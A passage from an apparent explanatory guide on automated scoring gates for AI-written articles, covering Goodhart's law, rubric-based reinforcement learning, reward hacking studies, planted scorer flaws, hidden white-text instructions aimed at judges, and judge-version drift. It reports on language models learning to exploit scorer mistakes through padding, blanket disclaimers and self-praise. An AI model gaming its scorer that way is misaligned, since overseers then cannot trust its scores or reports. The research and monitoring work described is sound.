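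Suppose one draft in 200 contains a formatting error that makes the scorer award full marks to a broken article. With five drafts per topic, the chance that at least one has the error is 2.5%. With 200 drafts it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%, so the publisher would almost always select a broken article. An audit of 100 ordinary drafts would probably miss the problem.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

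Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, all of which can occur at a scoring gate.

The regressional form needs only random error. A draft's score is partly quality and partly luck, so a publisher that picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky draft as well as a good one. For instance, the winner among twenty drafts may owe part of its lead to a weak paragraph that the scorer overlooked. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average only half of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality. A draft that scores 0.20 above the mean would be about 0.10 better than the average draft.

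This kind of luck inflates scores, but a higher score still means better quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that luck can't explain why their gold score fell. When errors are rare but very large, a higher score can mean lower quality, as the formatting example shows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that this happens among the highest scores if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality.

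Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection picks drafts unlike those on which the score seemed reliable. Suppose an editor notices that articles with eight sources are usually better than articles with three, and adds a criterion for source count. The criterion works while drafts have between three and eight sources. A gate that picks the best of several hundred drafts may choose an unreadable one with forty sources in 900 words.

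In the causal form, the publisher or the writing model changes a feature that used to accompany quality but didn't cause it. For example, well-reported articles often quote several people because the reporter interviewed them. If the scorer flags a draft for having too few quotations, the model can add three from old press releases, which raises the score without any more reporting. Revision loops are especially prone to this because the writer receives feedback on which features to change.

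The adversarial form involves someone with a different goal, such as a freelancer paid for each accepted article, who might hide an instruction to the scorer in white text on a white background. Zhao and colleagues list such hidden instructions among the risks of automated paper review. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial behaviour from their 2022 models, but warned that more capable models might manipulate a scorer and no longer follow the patterns measured in the study.

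The harm from retrying drafts depends on where the scorer makes mistakes as well as on the amount of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection among outputs and prompt revision, and shows that their vulnerability can't be ranked by how far they move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose a scorer overrates articles that open with a quotation from a government minister, and the model almost never writes such an opening. Five fresh drafts will probably not include one, but the first revision might if the scorer's feedback includes a request for "a more authoritative opening".

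## What happens when the writer is optimised for the score?

Training on the scores changes the writing model itself, whereas retries and best-of-n only change which drafts a publisher keeps. After training, all the model's drafts lean towards whatever the scorer rewarded, including things it rewarded by mistake. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

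### How a score becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to each question. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, grades each answer using a rubric written for that question, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each answer's reward with the group's average and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

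Suppose a group contained only the inaccurate Draft A (0.77) and the dull Draft B (0.74) from the earlier example. Draft A scores above the average of 0.755, so training would make the model write more like Draft A. Standard GRPO also divides each draft's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group, so a gap of 0.03 between the two drafts would change the model as much as a gap of 0.30.

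A gate with a pass mark of 0.75 treats scores of 0.80 and 0.95 alike, but training favours the higher one, so it keeps pushing the writer towards higher scores even when almost every draft would pass.

Training reinforces common ways of earning a reward more than rare ones. Suppose 5 of the 16 drafts get full marks and the rest get nothing. One contains original reporting, while the other four contain a padded list that the scorer wrongly counts as reporting. All five receive the same reward, so most of the adjustment favours padding. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a fixed scorer favours wrongly credited answers over correct ones with the same reward.

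### Tuning the prompt

Publishers that rent a writing model usually can't train it this way, but rewriting the prompt to raise the pass rate creates similar pressure. Suppose many drafts lose points for sourcing, so an editor tells the model to cite at least five sources, and it starts padding drafts with loosely relevant sources. The share of first drafts that are good stays at 40%, but the example gate now passes 40% of bad drafts instead of 20%. The pass rate rises from 46% to 58%, while the share of passed drafts that are good falls from 74% to 59%. If the correction formula still used the gate's old error rates, it would wrongly estimate that 58% of first drafts are good.

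Prompt tuning probably puts less pressure on the writer than training does, because it involves far fewer comparisons. An editor who tries 20 prompts on 50 drafts each uses 1,000 scores to choose one prompt. A medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used about a million scored answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers each, five times over) and adjusted the model throughout. An editor can also read a prompt and delete a bad instruction, which is much harder to do with a habit the model has learned.

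When Mahmoud and colleagues showed their model the rubric along with each medical question, its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Training with a weak scorer, without showing the model the rubric, never raised the score above 0.38. The original score therefore seems to have been low mostly because the prompt didn't include the rubric's criteria. A publisher that copies its criteria into the prompt could see a similar jump in its pass rate without getting better articles.

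### Training with a weak scorer

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, and three of the six also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. To separate real improvement from the scorer's mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak scorer and a strong scorer for both medical and science questions. All four runs used rubrics from RubricHub and the same training settings.

A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the answers but was not used in training. Before training, the weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong scorer, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. It costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak scorers.

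The two scorers seem more alike when measured against human experts. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.76 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80, about the same as the panel's members. A publisher that saw only those figures might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the current version of the model answer 300 test questions. They then looked at the criteria that the training scorer credited now but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated how many of these new credits were wrong:

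**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

If the newly credited criteria carry 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. The measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count as wrongly credited if even one panel member agrees with the scorer.

| Exploitation rate | Medicine | Science |
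|---|---|---|
| Weak scorer | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong scorer | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A large share of the weak scorer's credits were wrong from the start, partly because the model's answers met so few criteria. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its verdicts. If answers meet only about a quarter of the criteria, roughly a third of the credits it gave were mistakes.

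The exploitation rate can rise because the model finds more of the scorer's mistakes or because it runs out of real improvements. Both probably happened here. The training scorer's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the training scorer must have been giving more and more credit by mistake.

HealthBench provides an outside check. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1, which was neither a training scorer nor a panel member, graded the answers. The table shows the medical runs.

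| Training step | Weak scorer: panel's score | Weak scorer: HealthBench | Strong scorer: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak scorer, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but that doesn't match its listed scores.) With the strong scorer, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. Even the weak-scorer run finished well above its starting point on both measures, so the model learned more than how to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

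*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which shares an author with this study, found a similar pattern. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the training score kept rising while a quality measure that didn't depend on the training scorer or its rubrics fell 22 points from its peak.

The problem also occurred with larger writing models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak scorer on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All the models are small by current standards, and the researchers did each run only once, so a repeat with a different random seed might give somewhat different curves.

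The researchers also found a sign of when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it**

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training scorer's score didn't show when the panel's score had peaked, because it was always highest at or near the end of the run.

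### Three recurring mistakes

Across the four runs, the scorer wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups of roughly equal size.

In 36% of cases, the scorer accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. Suppose an editorial rubric requires a draft to name the minister who resigned and give her reason for resigning. A draft that names her but omits the reason should fail, but a scorer making this error would pass it. The study's prompt told scorers to fail an answer if any part of a criterion was missing. That instruction evidently isn't enough, which is another reason to split compound criteria.

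In 35% of cases, the scorer counted implied content as stated. For example, a criterion might require an article to say that a drug trial was too small to detect rare side effects. The scorer gives credit to a draft that mentions only that 40 patients took part, although many readers would miss the implication.

In the other 29%, the scorer accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't do what was required. Suppose a draft has to explain why a council rejected a plan for new flats. The draft describes how councils consider planning applications and quotes a resident, but never gives the reason. The scorer passes it because the passage is relevant.

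The weak scorer made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Switching to a stronger scorer would therefore reduce the number of mistakes without eliminating any type. Language models described and sorted the mistakes, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

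### A strong scorer with an incomplete rubric

A scorer can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse writing if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong scorer against those from the base model, the version before rubric training. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

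For the comparison without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Average rating | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. They were also nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100.

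These results depend partly on the judges' instructions, which told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This may have favoured the base model, although many editors would use the same standard. The same judges reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, but no physicians compared the answers, so the results only suggest which verdict a doctor would share.

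Mahmoud and colleagues trace the conflict to an imbalance in the rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require the answer to avoid something such as a false claim or an invented rule, made up 8.6%. An LLM classified the criteria and couldn't place the rest.

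During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to a total score out of 100. The share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Even if the trained model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points and still scored well above the base model.

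Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can learn to end every answer with advice to consult a healthcare provider, whether or not the patient needs one. An article-writing model might learn to add a background section, a quotation and a list of further reading to every article.

Rubric writers can't easily correct the imbalance. They can list ten facts an article should contain, but not every way it might be misleading, repetitive or slightly wrong. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers more errors, but the scorer then has to check every claim in the draft instead of looking for one sentence.

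The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, the answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). Longer answers may therefore have had more errors simply because they made more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims contains one error and an answer with 28 contains about three. The researchers didn't test their explanation directly by retraining the model with a more balanced rubric.

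When the judges rated the writing without the rubric, their overall ratings fell in all four runs, but they fell less with the strong scorer. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak scorer and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak scorer and 0.31 with the strong one. The science model trained with the strong scorer came closest to matching its base model, but won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

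### Evidence that rubric training helps

Despite these problems, rubric training can improve a model. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with rewards from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing. GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues later used as their weak scorer, both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from exploiting the grader's mistakes. GPQA is multiple choice, so a longer answer or an extra disclaimer doesn't raise the score. Rubric training therefore seems to have improved the model's reasoning or its use of what it knew, at least in science.

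The winning method also differs from most gates, which use a weighted sum. The judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so the weight of each criterion could vary. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights offered more control but could be brittle. A short list of general criteria applied to every question did worse than a rubric written for each question.

Some of the benefit may come from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a separate test, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9% on HealthBench. The score was 31.7% when the judge used in training was given the reference answer but no rubric, 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers, and 23.9% when the judge was given neither a rubric nor a reference answer. A publisher that wants similar gains would probably need good sample articles to base its rubrics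 on.

Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-scorer medical run also supports rubric training. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.316 on rubrics it had never trained on. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, it preferred the base model in 57% of cases, excluding ties. The average overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

The trained model's answers included more of the points physicians had listed, which raised its HealthBench score, but they were also longer and less accurate. A user who wants a checklist might prefer them, while an editor who has to publish them as articles might not.

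The overall rating fell less on HealthBench than on the study's own test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. But the model had trained on the less balanced rubrics, and the judges gave these ratings without seeing any rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller drop. The difference in questions is a more likely reason.

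Simply adding absence-based criteria may not help much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria, which describe common errors to avoid, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that pitfalls written by a language model are too vague to catch real errors. HealthBench may also be a poor test of these criteria. Presence-based criteria make up 76% of its weight, so a model that avoided more errors would score only slightly higher.

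### Planting a flaw in the scorer

Real scorers have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a flaw of their own. One judge scored each answer normally, and another checked whether it contained a chosen feature:

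**training reward = normal score + 0.5 if the feature is present**

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench questions and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each of the eight runs used one of four answer features: particular words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. They recorded the normal score separately from the reward, so they could see when the two began to diverge.

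The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers think the feature was too rare in those two runs for the model to find in time.

The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means successful answers were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to. The last column gives the model's score on a related benchmark, with its score after training without the planted flaw in brackets. The benchmark is HealthBench for the HealthBench runs and IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs.

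| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrase, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Fixed format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
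| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

On each task, the model learned to use a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good writing around it. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the model took much longer to learn to use it. This supports the idea that a scorer's flaws are easiest to exploit when they reward features common in good writing, such as a confident tone.

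Despite the delay, self-praise did the most damage in both sets of runs. It left the models worse than they were before any training, when they scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. A publisher that checked its model after 200 steps would have missed both cases.

Features seem to spread faster when the model can produce them more easily. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. The fixed format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B got it right only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might exploit the same flaw faster.

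The planted bonus was large, adding 0.5 to the reward when a normal score above 0.5 already counted as success. The relationship between the odds ratio and the timing also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Natural flaws may be much smaller than any of these bonuses, and could take longer to show or have less effect. The normal score also came from a language model with its own flaws, so the separation of the two scores shows only how the planted flaw affected training.

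Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when hacking begins. The agent reads the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from the training records, but not the separate normal scores. It compares early and late answers for a suspicious change, then searches for the step where that change began. Its best version was wrong by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where the change was gradual. General coding agents were less precise, and monitors that judged sampled steps separately missed three of the six cases.

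That comparison shows that an automated reader can often find known cases of hacking from ordinary records. But it covers only runs where hacking occurred, so it measures the automated reader's sensitivity, not how often it would flag a healthy run.

### Writing to fool the scorer

People tried to exploit automated scorers long before developers trained language models on rubric scores. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) examined how the essay-marking program e-rater could go wrong if an exam relied on it alone. According to the US National Council of Teachers of English, the researchers asked writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low.

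On essays designed to cause trouble for e-rater, human readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's were within one point of the readers' only 65% of the time. The program was more likely to score an essay too high than too low. It gave its top score of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question, and that readers scored very low. The 65% doesn't show how e-rater performed on ordinary essays.

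*Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the study, reports that newer versions of the program flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters. Researchers have also shown that deliberate manipulation can work on LLM judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* includes adversarial attacks among the vulnerabilities of rubric-guided training.

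## How does a scorer drift without being gamed?

A score can stop reflecting quality even if nobody exploits the scorer and no model trains on it. The judge model, its prompt, the drafts, the pass mark and the editors' standard can each change, and the same score then means something different about a draft. A publisher that tracks only the rejection rate often can't tell whether any of these changed, or which one.

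### A new judge or a new prompt

Many publishers rent their judge model, and providers replace these models every few months. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions review the same submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, which counted as favouring acceptance. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave 10% of them such a rating. With the newer version, 95 papers lost a favourable rating and none gained one. Two Gemini models differed by about as much (68% and 15% of 60 papers).

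The order of the papers changed much less. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73 although their acceptance shares were 44 percentage points apart, so a publisher that checked only correlation could miss most of the change. In a smaller sample, neither version matched human reviewers, who favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5.

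Much of the change came from the critiques. When Guo removed the scores and evaluative wording, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model found support in the papers for 83% of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and 87% of those Opus 4.6 listed. If that check is right, most of the extra weaknesses the newer judge found were real. A gate that deducts points for each weakness could therefore become much stricter because its judge had improved.

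A new version of a judge can be more lenient or stricter than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) scored 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, two upwards and three downwards. Staying with an old version isn't always possible, as the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

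An update can also shift some scores more than others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models on research proposals. The newer Gemma was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which no single adjustment to the pass mark can undo. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading them might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

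Editing the prompt can have similar effects. Guo's instructions included a sentence saying that most submissions are not accepted and asking for scores neither inflated nor deflated. Removing it raised the acceptance share of four models by 8 to 21 points. Replacing the software's standard system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's share from 82% to 57% but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings, so an edit's effect on one version may not carry over to the next.

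Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) found the same problem with 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks by more than the judges' ordinary inconsistency across repeated runs. The largest drop was 0.181, on the task with an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. This is a concern for rubrics with grades from 1 to 5, which are also ordered scales.

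Conversely, an editor can change a criterion without changing the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 83% of pairs involving the model Gemma and 68% of those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, but the figures are high enough that a publisher should test whether editing a criterion changes any scores.

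A new judge model or a new prompt usually causes a sudden change in the scores of identical drafts. To tell which caused it, the publisher needs a dated record of every model version and prompt.

### New kinds of drafts

A scorer that stays the same can still become less accurate if the drafts change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for one judge and two writing models. This value, the denominator of the earlier correction formula, is 0 for a judge that performs at chance and 1 for a perfect judge.

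| Same judge (Gemma 4 31B) | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The judge was so weak on Gemma 3's biology answers that its rejection rate would differ by only 18 points between a batch with no correct answers and a batch with only correct ones. Mistral Large, a judge from a different developer, showed the same gap in biology (0.09 and 0.38), so a judge's bias towards its own family of models can't fully explain the gap.

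Even if the assignments stay the same, a new writing model may produce a different kind of text, so that a given score no longer means what it did. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of problem "transport failure". Judges trained for the task may be especially vulnerable. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), most judges trained on current models' answers had difficulty with answers from newer models, but much less with answers from older ones.

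Rescoring old drafts won't reveal this problem, because their scores don't change. It shows up when editors approve a different share of new drafts with the same score. As in the earlier calibration example, that share can also change just because the model writes fewer good drafts, so only a fresh audit of passed and rejected drafts can show whether the scorer's sensitivity and specificity have changed.

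A change in the mix of topics can have a similar effect. The retry example had equal numbers of easy and hard topics, and 69% of first drafts passed on easy topics and 23% on hard ones. If hard topics grow to 70% of assignments, the gate's overall rejection rate rises from 54% to 63%, even though the rate for each kind of topic hasn't changed. The publisher can spot this by calculating a separate rejection rate for each topic.

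If the scorer is less accurate on the topics that have become more common, those separate rates aren't enough. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calibrated 13 judges' scores in one of eight subject areas and applied the calibration to another. The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two areas poorly predicted whether the calibration would still work (the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero). A cookery site that starts covering nutrition therefore needs editors' verdicts on nutrition drafts.

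### Lower pass marks and changing standards

A manager who needs more articles may lower the pass mark. In the example, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.60 raises the number of published articles from 460 to 620. Only 40 of the extra 160 are good, so the share of published articles that are good falls from 74% to 61%. Several small cuts could have the same effect without anyone deciding to accept lower quality. When the pass mark has dropped, more drafts pass and a growing number of published articles score just below the old mark, but the scores of old drafts don't change.

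Lowering the pass mark can be justified after a judge update if the new judge is stricter than the editors. But even if this restores the number of articles published, the new judge may pass different articles. When Guo took the top 30% of papers as ranked by each of two Opus versions, the selections shared only about 12 of 17 papers.

The editors' own standard can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for creating automated checks. The participants assessed a model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets, marking each output good or bad. The tool then searched for checks that matched their marks.

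Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant said of one rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

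People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only by grading. A publisher therefore can't finish its rubric before its editors have read any drafts. Reading a batch first should help, and one participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault improves a rubric, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the model rarely manages "all" is riskier. Editors who read hundreds of padded drafts might likewise come to accept padding. The study by Shankar and colleagues was small, used one task and lasted a single session, so some of the drift may have been participants working out what they had meant all along. The researchers doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A new writing model could therefore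 start it again.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied much more, with a test–retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could therefore be noise.

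Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they adjusted for how ratings had changed for the idea used in both rounds. The study is clearer evidence of inconsistency among experts than of a shared change in their standards. A publisher can check for a shared change by asking several editors to judge old drafts again without seeing the previous verdicts.

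### Learning only from published articles

Some publishers may retrain or adjust their gate using readers' ratings, complaints or corrections. This feedback exists only for articles that the gate passed. Even if readers judged every article correctly, the example publisher would learn about its 120 false accepts but none of its 60 false rejects.

The adjustments are therefore likely to make the gate stricter. Suppose the publisher responds to complaints by raising the pass mark from 0.75 to 0.85. The share of published articles that are good rises from 74% to 83%. The number of good articles rejected more than doubles, but readers don't complain about these because they never see them. If the scorer wrongly marks down every article written in the first person, no such article is published, so no reader can show that the scorer is wrong.

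Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, traces the idea in medicine to work from 1983 on patients who receive a definitive test only if a doctor suspects disease. Lenders face the same problem and, like the universities described earlier, often estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this "reject inference".

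These estimates can be wrong in ways the data doesn't reveal. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data includes everything that influenced the original decisions. One reason is that giving extra weight to published first-person articles can't help if the gate has let none through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) adds that no adjustment is possible for a factor nobody recorded, such as an editor's private doubts about a source. Auditing a sample of rejected drafts avoids both problems.

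### Rescoring a fixed set of drafts

An anchor set is a fixed collection of drafts with trusted human verdicts. The publisher rescores it periodically and whenever the model or prompt changes. Because the drafts stay the same, any change in their scores beyond random variation must come from the scorer.

Suppose the set has 200 drafts, of which half pass. The standard error of the pass rate is:

**√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points**

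A fall from 50% to 40% is nearly three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Comparing the verdicts draft by draft is a more sensitive test. If 22 drafts went from pass to fail and 2 went the other way, the standard error of the change is √24 ÷ 200, or about 2.4 points, so the 10-point fall is about four standard errors. The advantage shrinks if the scorer is inconsistent, so the publisher should first score the drafts twice with the same version to see how many verdicts change anyway.

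The comparison also shows changes that cancel out. If 20 drafts went from pass to fail and another 20 from fail to pass, the pass rate would still be 50%, even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed.

Comparing scores instead of verdicts can detect drift with fewer drafts. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The fifth and smallest, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. The number of drafts to rescore depends on the smallest shift that would matter to the publisher.

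The anchors should also resemble the drafts that the gate receives. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the pool (0.73).

Frequent checks for drift need a different statistical test from a single check, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 independent samples, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated running an ordinary test after every new anchor score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

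Li's alternative keeps a running product for each criterion and each direction of change. The product starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by a number that tends to exceed 1 if the scorer has moved in that direction. If the scorer hasn't changed, the product doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions give ten products, so the chance that any of them gives a false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone checks.

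With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new items, the method detected a real change of Gemini version in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took about 500 new items. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Li also tested whether the method could tell a stricter judge from worse writing. Li made the judge's prompt stricter in 120 runs on chatbot answers, half of them with a real decline in the writing as well. The method correctly attributed drift to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs. But it can't detect a change in the editors' standard, because the human verdicts on the anchors are fixed.

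### When the rejection rate stays the same

A gate can drift while its rejection rate stays steady, because changes in the drafts and the scorer can cancel out. All three gates below reject 540 of 1,000 drafts. The last column shows how many of 200 anchors would pass if half were publishable and the scorer treated them like new drafts.

| | First-draft quality | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outgoing quality | Good drafts rejected | Anchors passed |
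|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 40% | 85% | 80% | 74% | 60 | 105 |
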